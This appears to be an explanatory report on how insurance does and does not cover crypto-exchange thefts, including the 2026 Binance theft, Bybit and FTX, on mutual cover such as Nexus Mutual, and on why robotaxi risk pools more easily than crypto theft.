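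Capacity, the most that insurers will collectively cover for one risk, is harder to establish. The research vendor Yirifi puts the total for all crypto clients worldwide at roughly $3 billion. This is a rough estimate from a company with something to sell, but it is more useful than the market forecasts often seen in the press. The Reuters explainer cites one that valued the global crypto insurance market at $9.37 billion in 2025. If that means premiums, insurers collected about three times as much in a year as Yirifi thinks they could pay out in total. That is hard to believe, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or measure something else.

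### Careless staff and tricked staff

A policy's exclusions can matter more than its limit. A common exclusion removes cover when the firm managed its keys insecurely or negligently. After a theft, insurers check whether the exchange followed the required procedures for storing keys, accessing wallets and approving transactions. Many large thefts involve a mistake by someone at the firm, so the insurer may well have grounds to dispute the claim.

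Motor insurance and crypto insurance treat carelessness differently. If a British car owner ignores a safety-critical update and the car injures a cyclist, the insurer still has to pay the cyclist, though the owner may have to repay the insurer. A crypto insurer that can prove an exchange managed its keys poorly may not have to pay anyone. Unless the exchange has enough money to cover the loss, its customers then lose money because of a lapse they couldn't have seen or prevented.

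Yirifi identifies another gap in cover for fraud involving authorised transfers, in which a thief tricks someone with permission to move the assets into moving them. The customer's loss is the same whether the thief stole a key or persuaded an employee to use it, but the policy may not pay in the second case.

Conditions like these make sense because insurance that paid regardless would weaken the firm's incentive to protect its keys. Paying first, as in motor insurance, protects the victim better, but the insurer then bears the risk that a careless policyholder can't repay it.

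### State-backed attacks

In a 2022 market bulletin, Lloyd's announced that from March 2023 stand-alone cyber policies must exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Even a very large theft from a private exchange doesn't obviously do either. A partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, whom 채 cites, also says that state sponsorship doesn't automatically rule out cover.

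However, insurers can write broader exclusions than the minimum. Marcos Alvarez of the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS expects some insurers to dispute or deny claims when investigators attribute an attack to a state. Alvarez adds that nobody has tested these exclusions in a major loss of this kind, according to AsiaOne's *Binance $8 billion heist to prompt closer scrutiny by insurers* (2026), which reprints a Reuters story. An exchange may therefore need the FBI to identify the thief, even though the finding could give its insurer a reason to refuse the claim.

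The war exclusion matters most to a firm that has paid to add digital assets to its cyber policy, because without that addition the policy usually wouldn't pay for stolen coins, whoever took them. Crime and custody policies can also contain war exclusions, so the firm needs to check their wording.

### Can a customer claim from the insurer?

A crime or custody policy usually doesn't give an exchange's customers a direct right to payment. It is first-party insurance for the exchange, so the insurer owes the money to the exchange. Customers have a direct right to the money only if the policy names them as people to be paid or a local law gives them that right.

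Liability insurance is slightly more helpful. In Britain, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets someone with a claim against an insolvent firm pursue the firm's liability insurer. The claimant must still establish the firm's liability, and the insurer can generally rely on the policy's exclusions. US rules vary by state, but claimants commonly need a judgment against the firm before they can claim from its insurer. The cyclist, by contrast, can claim from an insurer without proving that anyone was at fault.

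According to CryptoSlate, the crime policies at Coinbase and Crypto.com pay if someone hacks the platform, but not if someone steals a customer's login details or a customer loses their own private keys. An uncovered loss can be a person's entire savings, even if it is too small to make the news.

A few insurers have sold policies directly to customers. A JD Supra article about the collapse of the exchange FTX describes one such policy, Crypto Shield, which offered between $2,000 and $1 million of cover. It was available only in some American states and for certain tokens on certain exchanges. It excluded tokens in wallets outside those exchanges, so it wouldn't have helped the saver whose smart contract paid a stranger. Members' funds that run on a blockchain do sell some cover for smart contracts.

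### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, at about 20:05 UTC (EconoTimes, *Binance Says It Replenished 95% of Its Estimated $6.3 Billion Loss*, 2026), attackers began taking crypto from the hot wallets of Binance, the world's largest exchange. The loss was about $6.3 billion, making this the largest crypto theft on record and roughly four times the size of the previous record. AsiaOne's reprint wrongly dates the theft to 5 November, but Binance had already described it in a statement on 30 October.

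According to 채, the attackers had spent months getting into Binance employees' computers and had also used an internal AI tool. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October said the company had found no evidence that a private key had leaked. The attackers had instead reached a system from which they could submit withdrawals. The method of attack could have mattered a great deal in an insurance claim. A policy for offline keys wouldn't have applied, and even a crime insurer that had agreed to cover crypto might have asked whether withdrawals from Binance's own systems counted as theft under the policy.

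Binance stopped deposits and withdrawals and promised to cover all losses. On 31 October, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking unit, but North Korea denied involvement. Barkley and Haidar (2026) reported in *Binance Restarts Withdrawals as Questions Linger on Record Hack* that Binance reopened withdrawals of Bitcoin and other major tokens on 1 November, with Bitcoin first, more than two days after the halt. Customers withdrew a net $4.7 billion over the following days. Binance did not finish restoring its withdrawal systems until 26 November.

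Customers couldn't access their assets during the halt, and when withdrawals reopened, bitcoin's price was about 5% lower than before the attack. Anyone who needed to sell elsewhere during those days may have lost money even though no coins were missing from their account. A cyber policy can pay an exchange for its lost revenue during an interruption, but it wouldn't normally compensate customers for missed trades.

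### Who paid Binance's customers?

Binance covered the loss with its own money, buying replacement coins on the open market and through private deals. By 31 October it had replaced 90% of the loss, including all the missing bitcoin and ether, but the rarer tokens took longer. On 12 November it announced that it had fully compensated users, Kommersant reported in *Binance возместила своим клиентам похищенные хакерами $6,3 млрд* (2026).

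In a statement reposted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Binance Crypto Security Incident* (2026), Binance listed three sources for the money: its Secure Asset Fund for Users (SAFU), the surplus in a "futures insurance fund", and its general treasury. The futures fund normally absorbs losses from traders who can't pay what they owe. Despite that fund's name, none of this was insurance, because no risk had passed to anyone outside Binance.

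SAFU is a reserve fund of Binance's own money, set aside to repay customers after a loss. Binance started it in July 2018 and funded it with a share of trading fees. In 2019, hackers took 7,000 bitcoin, then worth over $40 million, and Binance said the fund would cover the full loss (Tech Brew, 2019). The fund had grown to $1 billion by January 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2022), and was still about that size before the 2026 theft.

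It was far too small for a theft of this size. Lacsina, in *After a $6.3 billion hack, Binance's emergency fund is only half full*, reported in early December that SAFU held $500 million. If the fund started at $1 billion and Binance hasn't topped it up since, it contributed about $500 million:

$500 million ÷ $6.34 billion ≈ 8%

Even if Binance had emptied the fund, that would have covered only about 16% of the loss. This figure is approximate because bitcoin's price changes, and the fund held only bitcoin before the theft but now holds a dollar-linked token. Customers got their money mainly because the company had billions of dollars elsewhere.

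The promise to repay customers was also less secure than it sounded, because Binance's announcement included a standard notice that the company could change or withdraw it at any time. Customers may well have had rights under the terms of service or custody law, but relying on the announcement alone would have been risky. Binance has promised to refill SAFU but has given no date. Until the fund is refilled, it has only half its usual money to cover another theft.

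### Would insurance have covered the loss?

No available policy could have covered the full $6.34 billion, according to the experts in AsiaOne's report, and several policies together would also have fallen short. If Yirifi's estimate is right, Binance would still have been more than $3 billion short even with all the crypto cover in the world. At 2019 hot-wallet rates, insuring the full amount would have cost about $190 million to $317 million a year, if any insurer had offered it.

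The headline of Sellers (2026), *Binance's US$6.3bn hack began with a fake job offer*, adds that the exchange "had no cyber cover". Sellers attributes this to Bloomberg Law, which reported that Binance had been unable to get cyber insurance, a problem other crypto firms share. Binance has directors and officers insurance but hasn't commented publicly on its cover, so the claim rests on press reports.

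The missing policy probably made little difference to the main loss. An ordinary cyber policy would have helped pay for lawyers and investigators but would not have covered the stolen coins. A crime policy that covered crypto in hot wallets would have been more useful, but with a limit the size of Coinbase's, it would have paid only about 4% of the loss.

Freezing the stolen assets offered the largest possible reduction in Binance's loss. Tether and Circle issue stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar, and can block an address from moving them. They froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm (Chowdhary, 2026, *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*). The blockchain analytics firm Elliptic later counted about $2.85 billion frozen or seized out of $6.43 billion, or 44%. If Binance recovered all of that, its net loss would be around $3.5 billion.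 By early December, Binance had received none of the frozen or seized assets.

Industry advisers expect different effects on the insurance market. Jacqueline Quintal of the broker Marsh expects more questions when firms renew their policies, which typically last a year, but no material change in capacity, prices or cover. Alan Lyons, an insurance lawyer at Herrick, expects tighter wording and clearer exclusions. Insurers will also want to know how much money their clients keep at Binance, because one theft there could lead to claims from many firms at once. Lyons's prediction would be more worrying for customers, because a policy can keep the same limit and price while covering less.

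### Bybit had to borrow

In February 2025, Bybit, another large exchange, lost about $1.5 billion to the same North Korean group. It continued to pay its customers but relied much more on outside help. According to ben755 in *The $1.5B ByBit Hack*, Bybit raised nearly the whole amount through loans, deposits and other arrangements.

While the cause of Bybit's loss was still uncertain, one possibility was that attackers had compromised the company that supplied its wallet software. According to the same article, neither a custody policy nor a crime policy would have covered that. An exchange may be able to claim against its supplier, but the contract may limit the supplier's liability to a small fraction of the loss.

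Bybit was also less likely to recover the stolen assets, only about 3% of which were frozen, according to Elliptic. The thieves took mostly ether, which has no issuer that could freeze it. So Bybit's customers depended on other firms lending to the exchange at short notice. Lenders will do this if they think an exchange is otherwise healthy, but one that is already short of money can't count on it.

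### If the firm fails

Deposit insurance generally doesn't cover crypto. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation protects up to $250,000 per depositor, for each category of account, if an insured bank fails. It doesn't insure crypto assets or pay when a crypto exchange fails. If the exchange keeps customers' dollars in an insured bank, customers may have some protection if that bank fails.

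Investor compensation has similar limits. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces missing securities and cash, up to $500,000 per customer, when a member brokerage fails. It doesn't protect most crypto assets. The EU's main crypto law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, requires the offering document for a crypto asset to warn that investor compensation and deposit guarantee schemes don't cover it. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Crash Exposes Insurance Black Hole Hampering Crypto Recovery* (2023) reported that stock brokerage accounts often come with some cover against bankruptcy, and crypto platforms with little or none.

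Even if these schemes covered crypto, most would pay only when a firm fails, so they wouldn't cover theft from a solvent exchange. Private insurance doesn't fill the gap either. Yirifi describes insolvency as structurally uninsurable, and crime policies commonly exclude fraud by the policyholder.

Customers of a failed exchange have to claim in its bankruptcy, and what they recover depends largely on the terms of service. If the exchange held the coins in trust, customers may be able to get them back ahead of other creditors. If the terms made the coins the exchange's property, customers are creditors and have to share whatever is left. An insurance payment to the exchange may also be shared among all creditors.

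FTX shows how much the valuation method can matter. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, after its founder misused billions of dollars of customers' money. American bankruptcy law values claims in dollars as of the filing date, when crypto prices were very low, and FTX's plan valued one bitcoin at about $16,900. The court approved the plan in October 2024, and the first payments went out in February 2025. Customers with claims of up to $50,000 received about 119% of their claims' filing-date value, including interest.

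For someone who had held dollars at FTX, this was a surprisingly good result. Someone who had held one bitcoin received about $20,000:

$16,900 × 1.19 ≈ $20,100

By then a bitcoin cost more than $90,000, so the payment would have bought back less than a quarter of one. The customer had waited 27 months for it. Binance's customers kept their full balances in coins, and most could withdraw them within days.

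## How does mutual cover run on a blockchain work?

An exchange's crime policy does not cover a saver whose money a smart contract has sent to a stranger, but the saver can buy cover from other crypto users through a mutual. A mutual's members pool their money and compensate one another for losses. Nexus Mutual has operated on the Ethereum blockchain since May 2019 and offers cover on named smart-contract platforms, among other risks. Smart contracts hold the members' money and pay claims, but people decide which claims to approve.

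### Buying $100,000 of cover

The saver has to become a member first. According to Nexus Mutual's *Membership*, that takes an identity check and a fee of 0.002 ether, or about $4 at March 2026 prices. Nexus doesn't accept members from 27 countries, including China, India and Japan.

The saver then chooses a platform, an amount and a period. At an illustrative price of 2.6% a year, $100,000 of cover for 90 days costs:

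$100,000 × 0.026 × 90/365 ≈ $641

The price depends partly on demand. Members who manage pools of capital set a target price for each platform. Under Nexus Mutual's published pricing formula, each purchase raises the price by 0.2 percentage points for every 1% of the pool's capacity that it uses. The price then falls by 0.5 percentage points a day until it reaches the target or someone else buys. If a purchase at 2.5% used 15% of the capacity, the next buyer would face a price of 5.5% and pay $1,356 for the same $100,000 of cover.

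### Whose money is at risk

Members put capital into the mutual by buying NXM, a members-only token backed by the shared capital pool. They can also stake their NXM, which means locking it up behind particular platforms for 91 days to about two years. Nexus Mutual's *Staking* explains that stakers receive half of each cover fee in new NXM, which would be about $320 of the saver's $641.

In return, stakers take the largest share of any loss. Each NXM they stake supports cover worth twice its value. Nexus pays claims from the capital pool, and the system destroys staked NXM worth roughly half of each payment. Everyone who holds NXM bears the other half of the cost. Stakers therefore have good reason to examine a platform's code, or to find a pool manager who will. But Nexus Mutual's *Glossary* notes that the same stake can back several platforms at once, so one platform's failure can use up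 capital that also supports cover on the others.

### Making a claim

The saver would need Nexus Mutual's Protocol Cover. Its published terms cover losses from a bug that lets someone use a platform in an unintended way. They also cover some failures of price feeds, some failed sales of borrowers' collateral, and hostile takeovers of a platform's voting system. They exclude phishing, stolen private keys, theft by the people who control the platform, and bugs that were public before the cover began.

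Aave's pricing error in March 2026 would probably have qualified for cover. The terms treat a wrong price as a feed failure if it comes from a faulty configuration and is off by more than 2.5%, or 1% for stablecoins. Aave's feed was off by about 2.85%. A saver who typed in the wrong address would get nothing, because the program would have worked as intended.

The exclusion for stolen keys matters more. Later that month someone used a stolen key to create 80 million tokens on a platform called Resolv and took roughly $23 million to $25 million. According to Nexus Mutual's *Resolv Protocol*, Protocol Cover wouldn't have paid for the theft itself because the contracts "worked exactly as written", as eighteen audits had also found.

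To claim, the saver must show a loss from a wallet they control. Nexus usually records the wallet addresses when a member buys cover. The saver must wait 14 days after the event and file no later than 35 days after the cover ends. According to Nexus Mutual's *File a claim*, the saver must also pay a deposit of 0.05 ether, roughly $100 at March 2026 prices, and loses it if Nexus refuses the claim.

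The standard deductible is 5% of the cover bought, not 5% of the loss:

payment = the smaller of (loss − 5% of the cover) and the cover

A saver who lost the whole $100,000 would receive $95,000, and one who lost $60,000 would receive $55,000. Nexus subtracts any refund the saver has already received. After paying, it takes over the saver's rights to later refunds, much as a motor insurer does when it brings a recovery claim.

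Nexus Mutual's founder, chief technology officer and head of risk decide most claims. The mutual's *Claim Assessment* sets a 72-hour limit for voting, and two of the three votes are enough. The three must publish their reasons. A straightforward claim could be paid within about 18 days of the loss.

These assessors put up no money of their own to vote. Until November 2025, any member could vote on claims by staking NXM. Now the Advisory Board, a small group of members with special powers, can remove an assessor who votes fraudulently. It has 24 hours to reverse the vote. Two of the three assessors sit on that board. An assessor who holds NXM also bears a small part of the cost of every claim the committee approves, which is a mild reason to refuse claims.

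### What Nexus has paid and refused

Members had received more than $24.7 million by November 2026, according to Nexus Mutual's *FAQ*. About a quarter of that was paid on one day, 13 October 2026. Nexus Mutual's *Claims paid* lists payments of $4.55 million and $1.59 million that day to holders of cover on Neutrl USD, a stablecoin. Under Nexus Mutual's terms for this cover, holders could claim only if the token traded at least 10% below its reference value for seven days in a row.

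In March 2023, Nexus refused a $1.12 million claim on cover connected with Sherlock, a firm that audits smart contracts and sells its own protection. Six days later, it approved $1.01 million on the same cover. The quick reversal suggests that Nexus had objected to the amount or the evidence, rather than to whether the event was covered. Its guidance attributes most refusals to insufficient evidence.

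These sums are small next to the largest thefts. Before the Neutrl payments, the blockchain data company Dune put Nexus's active cover at around $90 million to $130 million. Even the higher figure is about 2% of the roughly $6.3 billion stolen from Binance in October 2026.

The record is also too short to show whether the prices are right. In 2025, underwriters earned more than $5.5 million in premiums while claims came to about $370,000, according to Nexus Mutual's *The Nexus Review*. But the two Neutrl payments together came to more than those premiums.

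### Three problems with crypto cover

Nadler, Bekemeier and Schär (2022), in *DeFi Risk Transfer*, identified three weaknesses in the blockchain-based cover then on sale. Sellers found it hard to prove they could pay, claims decisions were subjective, and people could buy cover for platforms where they had no money at stake.

A blockchain makes it easier to check whether a mutual can pay claims, because anyone can look up what its capital pool holds, while an ordinary policyholder has to rely on the insurer's accounts and its regulator. But Nexus Mutual doesn't aim to hold a dollar for each dollar of cover. Its *Minimum Capital Requirement* sets the minimum at active cover divided by 4.8, so $130 million of cover would require about $27 million in capital.

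Nexus Mutual appears to hold far more than this, since it advertises over $100 million in assets on its home page. It could pay every claim in its history several times over. It probably couldn't survive many platforms failing together, especially if the price of ether fell at the same time, because ether is one of the assets in the pool. According to Nexus Mutual's *Capital Pool*, members can redeem NXM for ether only while the pool is above its minimum, which stops them from draining it further in a crisis.

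Critics of voting on claims worried that one person could vote under many identities, or that a few large holders could outvote everyone else. Nexus's record shows why. In August 2022, when members still voted with staked tokens, they approved a $35,147 claim over the trading platform Bancor, and nine days later refused one for $1 million. The facts of the two losses may well have differed, but the larger claim would also have cost the voters far more, and an outsider couldn't easily tell whether the facts or the cost decided the vote.

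The current committee of named experts solves the problem of false identities, but its three members aren't independent because they all have senior roles in the organisation that pays claims. An insurer's own claims staff have a similar conflict of interest, though a policyholder can sue an insurer.

Someone who buys cover on a smart contract without having a deposit in it has a reason to want the contract to fail, and may be able to cause the failure if they have found a bug. Nexus largely avoids this by paying only for proven losses. Somebody has to check the proof, so a design without judges needs another way to tie cover to real deposits.

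### A protocol without judges

Nadler and colleagues proposed having depositors insure each other. Depositors all put the same kind of token, such as a dollar stablecoin, into a smart contract. For each $100 they deposit, they receive $50 of "A" tokens and $50 of "B" tokens. The contract puts half of the money into each of two lending platforms and withdraws it after a fixed period. It then repays the A holders before the B holders.

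Suppose the contract invests $200,000, so that each group starts with $100,000. Leaving interest aside, the outcomes are:

| Money that comes back | A holders receive | B holders receive |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $160,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 |

If one platform loses everything and the other loses nothing, the A holders still get all their money back. A cautious saver therefore sells B tokens and buys A tokens, and the gap between their prices works as the premium. In one of the proposal's examples, an A token starts at 1.02 and a B token at 0.98. At those prices, protecting $100,000 would cost about $2,000 for the period.

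This deals with all three problems. The money is in the contract from the start, the split is simple arithmetic, and the cover is attached to an actual deposit. If the contract can't withdraw the money because a platform has frozen, A holders choose first which platform's deposit tokens to take, and B holders get what is left.

This simpler cover is also much more limited. Both platforms have to accept the same underlying token. The term is fixed, so a saver whose platform fails in the first week may have to wait months for compensation. An A holder loses money if both platforms fail badly enough, as in the last row of the table. The design also needs enough people willing to hold B tokens, who could lose everything if one platform collapses.

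### BAKUP and automatic payout

*BAKUP* (Singh, Michalopoulos and Veneris, 2024) proposes a design meant to cover a wider range of events. Each dollar deposited in a smart contract creates a policy token and an underwriting token. If a specified event happens before the deadline, the policy token pays almost the whole dollar; otherwise, the underwriting token does. The two payments always add up to the original dollar, so the contract can't owe more than it holds.

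If each policy token cost 0.641 cents, the saver could buy $100,000 of cover for the same $641 as before. But somebody would have to lock up $100,000 to create those tokens, so a premium of 2.6% a year would return only 2.6% on that capital, before losses. A mutual that held only Nexus's minimum would need less than $21,000 behind the same cover, so the same premium would return about 12.5% on its capital, also before losses. Full backing is safer for the saver but will probably cost more. BAKUP lets users invest the locked money to earn interest, including through the protocol that Nadler and colleagues proposed, but those who do take on extra risk.

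In BAKUP, a separate program, rather than a claims committee, checks outside data and triggers payment if the covered event has occurred. In the main example, that event is a token meant to track ether falling below 0.95 ether. The program triggers payment only if an hourly average price from a trading pool and an independent price feed both show the fall.

This kind of cover typically pays an amount that doesn't match the loss, a problem insurers call basis risk. Suppose the saver holds $100,000 of the token and buys $100,000 of cover. If the price falls to 0.94, the saver has lost about $6,000 relative to ether but receives nearly $100,000. If it stops at 0.96, the saver has lost $4,000 and receives nothing. Singh and colleagues reduce this mismatch by selling separate policies for falls below 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, so that a worse fall triggers more of them. Adding more thresholds brings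 the payment closer to the loss but doesn't make the two equal.

Bad data can cause a larger error. After the Resolv theft, some lending platforms used a price feed that still listed the token at $1 after its market price had collapsed. Automatic cover that relied on that feed would have paid nothing. Requiring two sources to agree makes false payments less likely, but one stale feed can then block a valid payment. For events that are hard to measure, BAKUP can refer the question to an outside dispute service, where people judge the claim.

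Anyone can buy BAKUP's policy tokens on the open market, even if they have no deposit to protect. The design therefore does not prevent over-insurance, and a buyer without a deposit is betting on a failure.

Nexus also objects that automatic cover ignores refunds. After the Resolv theft, one lending platform promised to repay its users in full, while others had not yet decided what to do. Cover triggered by the token's price would have paid out before anyone knew who would end up with a loss. Nexus has an interest in this argument because it sells the rival product, but the argument seems right. Automatic payout is most useful when speed matters and the measured event closely tracks the buyer's loss. The Neutrl cover combined the two approaches by requiring a measured fall in price and having people check the claim.

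### Is it insurance, and can a refused member sue?

Nexus states in its FAQ that its cover is "not a contract of insurance". Under the terms of Protocol Cover, the mutual "may approve" a claim that meets the conditions, so it has discretion to pay but no legal duty to do so. In *Medical Defence Union v Department of Trade*, the English High Court held that doctors who had only a right to have their requests for help considered did not have insurance.

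Other countries' courts and regulators could still treat a mutual that calls itself discretionary as an insurer, particularly if it almost always pays valid claims. For now, Nexus Mutual's *The State of Crypto Insurance Q1 2026* (2026) describes discretionary mutuals such as Nexus as unregulated. Members therefore shouldn't expect the capital rules, complaints services or compensation funds that may protect an insurer's customers.

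After a claim is refused, the member's most practical option is to read the assessors' reasons and file again with better evidence, as the Sherlock claimant apparently did. Filing again requires another deposit. The member can also report fraud to the Advisory Board during the 24 hours before a decision becomes final, but an honest mistake doesn't give the board grounds to reverse the vote.

Going to court would be much harder. Nexus Mutual's *Member Agreement* (2022), governed by British Virgin Islands law, makes the results of the mutual's smart contract final and "non-appealable". It bars most legal proceedings over the mutual's affairs without other members' consent, except to enforce the agreement's express provisions. It provides for arbitration after certain exceptional events, but an ordinary refusal of a claim probably isn't one of them. The agreement also states that the mutual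 is not a legal person, so it is unclear whom a member could sue.

A court might decline to enforce such a broad ban against an ordinary consumer. Even then, the member would have to show that the assessors had misused their discretion, and might win only a reconsideration of the claim. Nexus Mutual could choose to offer more recourse. Its kidnap and ransom cover is also discretionary, but English law governs it under the published terms, and English courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes.

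## Why are crashes easier to insure than crypto thefts?

Nexus Mutual can sell several dollars of cover for each dollar of capital because it doesn't expect all its members to claim at once. Motor insurers make the same assumption much more safely because they cover very large numbers of cars, and most crashes are independent of each other and cause modest losses. Their total claims therefore change fairly little from year to year. Crypto insurers have few customers, and a handful of thefts account for most of the money lost.

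### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose an insurer covers n customers, and each has the same probability p of losing an amount L during the year. If the losses are independent, meaning that one customer's loss makes another's no more likely, then:

expected total = n × p × L

standard deviation = L × √(n × p × (1 − p))

The standard deviation measures how far the total typically strays from what the insurer expects. Dividing it by the expected total gives the relative spread:

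relative spread = √((1 − p) / (n × p))

If an insurer covers 10,000 vehicles that each have a 1% chance of a crash, it expects 100 crashes, with a standard deviation of about 10% of that total. If it covers 20 exchanges that each have a 5% chance of a theft, it expects one theft, with a standard deviation of about 97% of that total. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates of the real risks.

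On these numbers, the exchanges' insurer would face no thefts in 36% of years and three or more in about one year in 13. If it charged only enough to cover an average year, three thefts would cost it three times what it had collected. In an equally rare bad year, the motor insurer would face about 115 crashes instead of 100. The crypto insurer therefore has to hold far more capital for each dollar of premium, and its customers pay for that capital.

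The crypto insurer also learns more slowly. If it saw no thefts for two years, it still couldn't be confident that the annual risk was 2% rather than 5%. The motor insurer has about 100 crashes to study after one year.

All this changes if losses are correlated, which means that they tend to happen together because they share a cause. If the correlation between any two customers' losses is ρ, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is multiplied by:

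1 + (n − 1) × ρ

| Pool | Spread if independent | Spread at ρ = 0.0001 | Spread at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 exchanges, p = 5% | 97% | 98% | 106% |
| 10,000 vehicles, p = 1% | 10% | 14% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 vehicles, p = 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes losses from the 10,000 vehicles about as unpredictable as losses from the 20 exchanges, and adding another 990,000 vehicles hardly helps. The correlation would be about this high if a coin toss each year decided whether the cars' software was perfect, so that none crashed, or bad enough to give every car a 2% chance of crashing. If the coin toss instead set every car's risk at either 0.9% or 1.1%, the correlation would be about 0.0001. How easily automated cars can be insured therefore depends partly on how much the risk can change for all of them at once.

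### How often do people claim against robotaxis?

Waymo and Swiss Re, which mainly insures other insurers, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. Waymo (2024) estimated that human drivers would have had 78 and 26 over the same distance, so the reductions were 88% and 92%. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving 2018–2021 models that had features such as automatic emergency braking.

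Liability insurers pay for claims, so a count of claims is more useful to them than a count of crashes. But the study found only two injury claims, and both were still open, so their final cost was unknown. There could easily have been five or six by chance, though that would still have been far below 26. Waymo also helped write the study, and other robotaxi companies may do worse.

Companies have to report automated-vehicle crashes to the federal road safety regulator. Many of these are trivial, and human drivers often don't report similar crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for this difference in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers help to fund. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for only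 22%.

By that standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, excluding interstates and freeways. The rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside.

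Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or might have been, the main contributor to only 10 of the 64 crashes. A liability insurer mostly pays for crashes its policyholder caused, which may be why claims fell by more than crashes did.

The results vary widely by city and type of crash. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. For crashes involving cyclists, Waymo's rate was 19% above the human rate, but with only three such crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to more than three times as high. In its own analysis of a larger sample, Waymo reports 85% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

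### Is that enough to set a price?

The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), an American trade body, says insurers still need credible data on how often losses happen, how large they are, what causes them and what repairs cost before they can rate automated miles differently from human-driven ones (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). In its *Statement of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies* (2026), submitted to a Senate committee, NAMIC also raised doubts about whether industry-reported data are complete and reliable. It supports a bill that would make companies report their mileage.

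NAMIC's objection is clearly right for companies other than Waymo, because they publish little or no mileage and outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. NAMIC is also right that fewer crashes don't guarantee proportionately lower costs, since a minor bump can break an expensive sensor. But the objection is weaker for Waymo, because a claims study and a separate study of crash reports both point to much lower risk.

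Insurers don't have to choose between trusting a small sample and ignoring it. They can use a credibility weight, Z, which rises towards 1 as a customer's record grows:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied this to 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026. The average was 5.59 crashes per million miles. That is much higher than IIHS's figure because it includes crashes that IIHS would have left out as too minor. Phoenix had a rate of 2.90 and a weight of 0.455:

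0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59 ≈ 4.37

The estimate for Phoenix is closer to the average than to the city's own record, even after roughly 47 million miles. Austin had only 7 million miles, so its own record gets a weight of 0.115, and its high rate of 10.15 raises its estimate only to about 6.1. These figures include crashes for which Waymo wasn't at fault, so an insurer would need to repeat the calculation with liability claims, which were about a tenth as common.

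Crash risk is much harder to price in new cities. For Miami, Jang's model gave a 95% range of 0.05 to 11 crashes per million miles, which is far too wide to set a sensible price. Each software release also changes the risk, so an insurer's old data may no longer apply.

Even so, some insurers already charge less for automated driving. Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when the car's Full Self-Driving system is on, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026). If mileage determined the whole premium, a driver who used the system for 40% of their miles would save 20%:

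0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

The discount does not prove that the system halves the risk. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving has generally required a human to supervise it, so Lemonade is pricing the human and the software together. Drivers may switch it on where driving is easiest, and those miles would be cheaper to insure anyway. An insurer may also cut its price to win customers.

PYMNTS reports that Allianz Partners has agreed to provide Waymo with fleet and product liability insurance for its driverless taxi launches in London and Munich. Waymo has little or no record in either city, so the agreement suggests that missing data make accurate pricing harder but don't stop a large insurer from offering cover.

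### A few thefts make up most of the losses

Each year's total for crypto thefts depends on a few very large thefts, so it is mostly a coincidence that the totals for 2024 and 2025 were almost the same. Catenaa's *Crypto Hacks Total $3.4B in 2025 as Wallet Attacks Surge* (2025) gives Chainalysis's total for 2024 as $3.38 billion, compared with $3.41 billion for 2025.

In 2025 the three largest thefts accounted for 69% of the value stolen from crypto services, and the largest was more than 1,000 times the median, according to Payment Expert (2025). The largest was the $1.5 billion theft from Bybit, so the median was below $1.5 million. An insurer that predicted the typical theft quite well could still have been wrong about the total by more than a billion dollars.

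Crypto is harder to insure than the pooling formula suggests, because the formula assumes that every loss is the same size. Crypto losses vary so much in size that one customer's loss can account for most of the pool's total. A policy limit caps the insurer's payout, but the exchange then bears any loss above the limit.

The 2026 figures are even more uneven. The security firm Blockaid counted a little over $1 billion in losses in the first half of the year, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). It called this the most-hacked half-year on record, with more verified attacks than in all of 2025. In October, thieves took about six times that amount from Binance in a single theft. Firms count thefts differently, so Blockaid's total isn't strictly comparable with Chainalysis's, but no reasonable adjustment would make crypto theft losses as evenly spread as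 losses from car crashes.

The thefts also share a cause, because North Korean hackers commit a large proportion of them. The Block reports Chainalysis's estimate that North Korea stole at least $2.02 billion in 2025, about 59% of the total. A group whose method works at one exchange has good reason to try it at others. After the Binance theft, the insurance lawyer Alan Lyons said a loss this large leads underwriters to re-examine "their whole crypto book", according to Claims Journal's *Binance $6.3 Billion Heist Prompting Closer Scrutiny By Insurers* (2026).

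Thieves also look for weaknesses and change their methods when defences improve, unlike the bad weather that causes some crashes. This is probably the most important difference between the two risks. North Korean groups have placed their own IT workers inside crypto firms and impersonated people to deceive executives, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Thefts Reached $3.4 Billion in 2025*. ForkLog, also reporting on Chainalysis's research, describes private keys as the main single point of failure at centralised services. An insurer that focused on key storage for that reason would have missed the weakness at Binance, where the attackers apparently didn't need a key.

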